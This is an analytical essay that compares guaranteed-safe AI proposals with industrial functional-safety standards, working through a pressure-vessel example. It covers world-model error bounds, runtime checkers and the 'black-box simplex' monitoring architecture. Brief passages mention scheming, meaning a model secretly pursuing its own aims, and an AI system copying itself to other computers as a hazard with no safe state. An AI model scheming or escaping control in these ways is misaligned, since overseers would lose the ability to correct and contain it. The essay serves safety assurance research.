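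The disadvantage is that assumptions can change without anyone noticing. Suppose the owner changes the relief valve's assumed failure rate from once in 100 demands to once in 1,000. The trip is then allowed to fail on one demand in 20. In a two-part specification, the required level drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1, and a reviewer will want to know why. A single bound on ruptures stays at once in 100,000 years, so the reviewer would have to compare two versions of the world model to find the change.

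Dalrymple and colleagues' historical example of bridges shows why measuring outcomes is still appealing. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and the failure rate later fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. Those figures include every collapse, whether the engineer misunderstood the load or the iron was bad. But they come from records of real bridges, whereas a verifier's bound is calculated from a model.

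### Four sources of error

If a guaranteed-safe AI system causes harm, at least one of four things has gone wrong. The system broke its safety specification in a way the world model allows for, the world model was wrong, the safety specification was wrong, or the equipment that checks the system and shuts it down failed. The chance of harm is therefore at most

$$p_{\text{violation}} + p_{\text{model}} + p_{\text{specification}} + p_{\text{equipment}}$$

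This holds even if the errors are related, because adding the probabilities can only overstate the chance that at least one of them occurs.

| Source of error | Example at the vessel | IEC 61508 and IEC 61511 | Guaranteed-safe AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violation within the model | The AI system closes the valve too late on some demands | Quantified roughly, in the hazard study's arithmetic | Quantified by the verifier |
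| Wrong model | The pressure rises twice as fast as assumed | Not quantified; staff compare assumed rates with experience | Not usually quantified; cautious models and monitoring |
| Wrong specification | The pressure limit is 26 bar instead of 16 | Not quantified; reviews and validation | Not quantified; audits, or several safety specifications at once |
| Failed equipment | The backup valve sticks | Quantified for random hardware failures | No figure; the backup must be "trustworthy" |

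A perfect proof reduces the first term to zero and leaves the other three unchanged. The two traditions have different strengths, but neither has a good way to measure the second and third terms.

Dalrymple and colleagues make suggestions for both. Where people disagree about what is safe, the verifier can check the AI system against several safety specifications, or a distribution over them. If the system satisfies ten versions, it is unsafe only if all ten are wrong. They are more likely to be wrong together if the same people wrote them all, just as dirty gas can jam two valves at once.

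The position paper describes a proposal by Tegmark and Omohundro to build sensors, memory and processors with proofs that each meets its specification, and to combine these components into larger proved systems. The stated reason is that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physics of the underlying hardware. Such proofs would help against design errors and tampering, but the valves would still need failure rates and a test interval.

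### A perfect proof and an imperfect model

Suppose an AI system controls both the compressor and the feed valve, and the vessel has no relief valve or separate trip. The safety specification is correct, and the verifier has proved that, relative to the world model, the pressure never exceeds 20 bar.

A footnote in the position paper gives a way to allow for the world model being wrong. If this happens with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step, a system that satisfies its safety specification in the model should satisfy it in reality, over $n$ steps, with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With steps of one hour and $\epsilon$ at one in a million, the chance of a violation within a year is at most

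$$1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^{8760} \approx 0.0087$$

or about 0.9 per cent. The owner accepts 0.001 per cent, so the bound is nearly 900 times too high, although the proof is perfect.

To bring the bound down to 0.001 per cent a year, $\epsilon$ would have to be about $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ per hour, which is in the SIL 4 band for continuous mode. The comparison is only numerical, because the band applies to dangerous failures of a safety function, such as those caused by worn parts, and not to wrong equations. It still indicates roughly how good the world model has to be.

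Demonstrating such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would require running the world model without an error for about 300,000 years, or for 300 years across a thousand identical vessels. Model errors are easier to observe than ruptures, since a monitor can compare every predicted pressure with the measured one. But most of this evidence would come from ordinary operation, and the errors that matter most probably occur in rare conditions.

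The figure also cannot be interpreted without its time step. If each step were one second long, the same one in a million would apply about 31.5 million times a year, and the bound would be close to 100 per cent.

Approving the AI system for one day at a time reduces the yearly bound only if the daily review finds a wrong model before it does any damage. Without that, the bound for a single day is 0.0024 per cent, and 365 such days add up to the same 0.9 per cent a year.

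Suppose the system also has a checker, a device that examines each command and blocks any that the proof doesn't cover. Its rate of dangerous failures is $10^{-7}$ per hour, the lowest rate in the SIL 2 band for continuous mode. In the table, any model error or checker failure counts as a violation.

| Model errors per hour | Checker failures per hour | Upper bound on violations within a year |
|---|---|---|
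| $10^{-6}$ | 0 | 0.87% |
| $10^{-6}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 0.96% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | 0 | 0.001% |
| $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ | $10^{-7}$ | 0.089% |

The checker hardly affects the total with the poorer world model, but with the excellent one it accounts for nearly all of the total and puts the bound at almost 90 times what the owner accepts. Improving the world model beyond a certain point is wasted effort unless the hardware improves too.

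All these figures are upper bounds, and the real risk could be far lower because a fault does not always cause harm. If the pressure rises at 0.21 bar per second instead of 0.2, the model is wrong but no harm results. A failed checker does no harm while the AI system proposes only safe commands. If one model error in 100 led to excess pressure, the 0.87 per cent would fall to 0.0087 per cent, which is still nearly nine times too high. The fraction of model errors that lead to excess pressure could be larger for an AI system that optimises hard. If the system runs the vessel at 19.5 bar to store more gas, a small error that would have been harmless at a lower pressure could push the vessel over its limit.

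Independent protection greatly relaxes the requirement on the world model. If the vessel gets back its relief valve, which fails once in 100 demands, the owner can accept excess pressure once in 1,000 years, or about $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ errors per hour in total. The checker accounts for most of that, which leaves $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ per hour for the world model, about 12 times as much as before. The calculation assumes that whatever makes the world model wrong doesn't also block the relief valve, but dirty gas might do both.

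Bengio and colleagues avoid relying on one world model, but they don't remove this source of error. If the true theory isn't among those considered, their convergence result can be adapted to show that belief settles on the theories closest to the truth, meaning those that best predict the data. Such a theory may predict ordinary pressures almost perfectly and still be wrong about fires.

### AI Safety Levels and safety integrity levels

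According to a footnote in the position paper, the AI Safety Levels (ASLs) that the AI company Anthropic introduced in its voluntary commitments of 2023 can be understood as a type of SIL framework. In the paper's summary, an ASL-1 system poses no meaningful catastrophic risk. An ASL-2 system shows early signs of dangerous capabilities, but the risks still seem limited. An ASL-3 system substantially increases the risk of catastrophic misuse or has some ability to act autonomously. Higher levels, which the 2023 scheme left vaguer, cover AI at or above human level.

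The comparison is misleading, because an ASL classifies the thing that might cause harm, while a SIL classifies the protection against it. In the vessel example, the equivalent of an ASL would be a rating for the volume and pressure of the gas, whereas SIL 2 is a rating for the trip. The footnote's other comparison is with the American biosafety levels, on which Anthropic loosely modelled its scheme. That comparison fits better, because biosafety levels match a laboratory's precautions to the organisms it handles.

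*On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020) explains how an AI system could have a real SIL. The hazard analysis treats any control system as a black box and bases the SIL on the consequences of wrong behaviour, so it makes no difference whether the box contains a neural network or ordinary electronics. By this method, the same AI model could need SIL 3 in one job and no SIL in another, although its ASL would be the same in both. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves cite Khlaaf (2023) for the point that the right safety specification depends on the application.

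Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, are more cautious than the footnote and call such levels a "potential analogue" of SILs. They note that SILs start from a risk assessment and usually rest on industry standards, and they would like similar standards for the individual hazards that the AI levels cover. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) treats the ASLs as a scale of how critical a system is, and says that no standard specifies how much assurance is enough. SIL 2 comes with a numerical range and a list of techniques, but the ASL definitions in the position paper don't state how likely any safeguard must be to work.

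In practice, developers have used such levels as triggers. According to the November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), at least 12 companies had published or announced safety frameworks, which commonly require stronger protections once a model crosses a capability threshold. The update also found that the frameworks lacked clear methods for defining acceptable risk and for linking capabilities to it. The companies had identified hazards and chosen protections, but they had skipped the step that the standards place in between, which is to calculate a target for each protection.

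For example, Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced the risk of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, from over 10 per cent to under 1 per cent. If this result carried over from tests to real use, it would reduce the risk somewhat more than tenfold. Numerically, that is at the bottom of the SIL 1 range, and only slightly more than IEC 61511 allows for an ordinary control system that does not conform to the standard.

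### Objections and replies

Much of the published criticism of guaranteed-safe AI concerns the world model. Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Dickson's example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Its engineers formally verified that the landing software had no internal faults, but they had no proof that the rover would land. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes roughly a fifth of the failure risk to software. On these figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from 50 to about 40 per cent.

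Dickson is less convincing about estimates. Dickson finds a guarantee that a DNA synthesis machine will never make a dangerous pathogen much more interesting than an estimate that it will do so 1 per cent of the time. But every figure in an integrity requirement is an estimate, and nobody at a chemical plant expects a failure rate of zero. The difference between one in 100 and one in 100 million is what matters. In a comment on Dickson's article, Martinez Suñe similarly replies that the safety specification may itself contain probabilities of harm, and that the approach doesn't depend on a failure rate of zero. That is correct, although the word "guaranteed" can easily suggest that it does.

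Ammann answers that world models need to be sound rather than exact. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees can be correct when a precise prediction would be wrong. For the vessel, it is safer to assume that the pressure rises by at most 0.4 bar per second than by at most 0.2.

A world model can be so cautious that no useful system satisfies the safety specification. For the vessel, with a 10-second response and a sensor error of 0.2 bar, assuming that pressure can rise by up to 0.4 bar per second requires a trip point below 15.8 bar, which is still workable. Above 0.66 bar per second, the trip point would have to be so low that normal operation could set it off. Choosing between a model that is likely wrong and one that is unusable is then a judgement about the physics, which no verifier can make.

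Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who have long experience of assuring critical systems such as flight controls, doubt that learned models can be sound in this sense. In *Models Are Central to AI Assurance* (2024), they explain that a self-driving car builds its picture of the world with machine learning, and that under their approach nobody can assure the picture's accuracy. They recommend guards and several layers of defence. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), they add that testing alone can't support very high confidence, so engineers also need to understand thoroughly how critical components work. They consider such understanding infeasible for machine learning.

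In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), Bloomfield and Rushby also criticise the field's shift of attention from "safe use of AI" to "safe AI". If they are right, the functional and integrity requirements should apply to simple equipment around the AI system, as they do for the vessel's trip.

Feakins and colleagues expect formal methods to struggle with large neural networks. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI are closer to this position than their argument suggests. Ammann largely agrees with it, and says the aim is to check what the AI system produces against a formal model of the world, without proving anything about the network itself.

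Ammann's best example is the "black-box simplex" architecture, which pairs an advanced controller with a simple baseline controller. The verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the baseline controller could still recover the system. If it can't show this, the baseline controller takes over. The verifier doesn't have to show that the advanced controller is always safe.

At the vessel, the baseline controller closes the feed valve within 10 seconds. With the pressure rising at 0.2 bar per second and the same sensor error, it must start by 17.8 bar. Because the system looks two one-second steps ahead, it must hand over at 17.4 bar. The design now has a trip point, a response time and a safe state, and the chance that the baseline controller's valve sticks is an ordinary PFDavg. The architecture restores the standards' division, with the AI system in the role of the ordinary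 control system.

The architecture still depends on the world model. If the pressure actually rises at 0.4 bar per second, a handover at 17.4 bar lets it reach 21.4 bar, whereas a conventional trip at 16 bar would only just hold it to 20 bar. The verifier let the AI system use the margin that a cautious engineer would have kept for errors in the world model. The architecture also needs a safe state to fall back on, which may not exist for some hazards, such as an AI system that has already copied itself to other computers.

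One critic, whom the position paper's team had offered co-authorship, commented under Ammann's reply that runtime monitoring is an excellent idea but would be "entirely pointless" if people believed they had a guarantee. This is a fair point against a claim of certainty. Against a bound it fails, because a bound with a known gap is exactly what another protection layer is for. The monitor then needs figures of its own. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability one in a million per hour, the monitor notices nine errors in ten in time, and the backup fails on 0.0029 of demands. The bound on violations is

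$$0.0087 \times (0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.0029) \approx 0.0009 \text{ per year}$$

Nearly all of this comes from errors that the monitor misses, so a better backup valve would make almost no difference.

Dickson also asks how anyone can know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes, and concludes that proofs about physical systems would need intensive, continuous inspection. Process plants already do something like this, with validation after installation and proof tests for as long as the plant runs. Ammann suggests cryptographic authentication and tamper-resistant hardware. These would help show that the right program is installed, but they wouldn't show that the valve still moves.

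Dickson expected AI to make good progress in proving theorems but much less in modelling and specification. AI systems have since become very good at proofs. This mainly reduces the chance of a violation within the model, the source of error that verifiers already handled best.

### One guarantee in two parts

A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes a distinction similar to the one between an action and an outcome. A programmer can prove that a program never runs two motors in opposite directions. Proving that the program's harmless-looking messages never trigger an unknown bug in a server elsewhere would require a description of everything the program might affect. Rewriting a bound on harm as a safety function can turn the second kind of claim into the first.

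The position paper's DNA screening example bounds the risk that somebody uses an ordered sequence to cause harm. As written, this is an integrity requirement with no functional requirement.

At least two different functions could go with it. Ammann would check each protein that a virus's genes encode against the proteins on the surface of human cells, and treat the virus as harmless if none of the viral proteins could help it get in. In the comments on Ammann's reply, Omohundro, one of the position paper's authors, describes a simpler arrangement in which a biosafety board keeps a list of approved sequences and the synthesis machine makes only those.

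The two functions fail in different ways. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds says that predicting biological harm is far beyond current science. Ammann's check is cautious enough to avoid simulating a whole body, but Ammann says it would also reject some useful gene therapies. Dickson points out that DNA can do harm by other routes, for example if inserted directly into a cell's genome. In the standards' terms, that is a separate hazardous event and needs its own safety function. Checking an order against a list is far easier to prove correct, but it leaves the whole biological problem to the board and stops all work on new sequences until the board approves them.

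The next table uses Ammann's check.

| Part | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Hazardous event | A virus made from an ordered sequence infects people |
| Functional | Action | Refuse the order if any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell |
| Functional | Safe state | The machine has not made the sequence |
| Functional | Response time | Before synthesis begins |
| Functional | Trip point | Blank: how strong a predicted interaction leads to refusal |
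| Functional | Dangerous combinations | Blank: what happens when separate orders are harmless alone but not together |
| Functional | Detected fault | Blank: whether the machine stops if the screening program fails |
| Functional | Bypass | Blank: who may release an order that the check refused by mistake |
| Integrity | Tolerable risk | A bound, but without a value |
| Integrity | Demand rate | Blank: how often somebody orders a dangerous sequence |
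| Integrity | Probability of failure on demand | Blank: it follows from the tolerable risk and the demand rate |
| Integrity | Testing | Blank: how often, and with which sequences |

The safe state and response time are easy to fill in, because a machine that hasn't started can wait. Most of the other blanks need a decision from somebody with authority over the machine, which a better verifier wouldn't replace. Ammann's fuller plan is to refuse only the dangerous sequences for which nobody can make a neutralising antibody, and to keep antibodies against the rest ready for use. The antibodies would then be a second protection layer, so somebody would also have to decide how much of the risk reduction each layer must provide.

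The integrity requirement could be quite ordinary. If, for illustration, somebody orders a dangerous sequence once every two years and society accepts one release every 10,000 years, the check can miss at most one dangerous order in 5,000, which is in the SIL 3 band. Catching all of about 23,000 dangerous test sequences would demonstrate this with 99 per cent confidence, provided that real orders resembled the test sequences.

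They might not, because the people who place such orders may be trying to get past the check. A determined customer would look for the orders that the check handles worst and could repeat one that had worked, whereas control failures at the vessel aren't chosen to defeat the trip. Safety integrity is a probability under stated conditions, so the specification would also have to state what the customer knows about the check and how many attempts the customer gets, but those entries are blank too.
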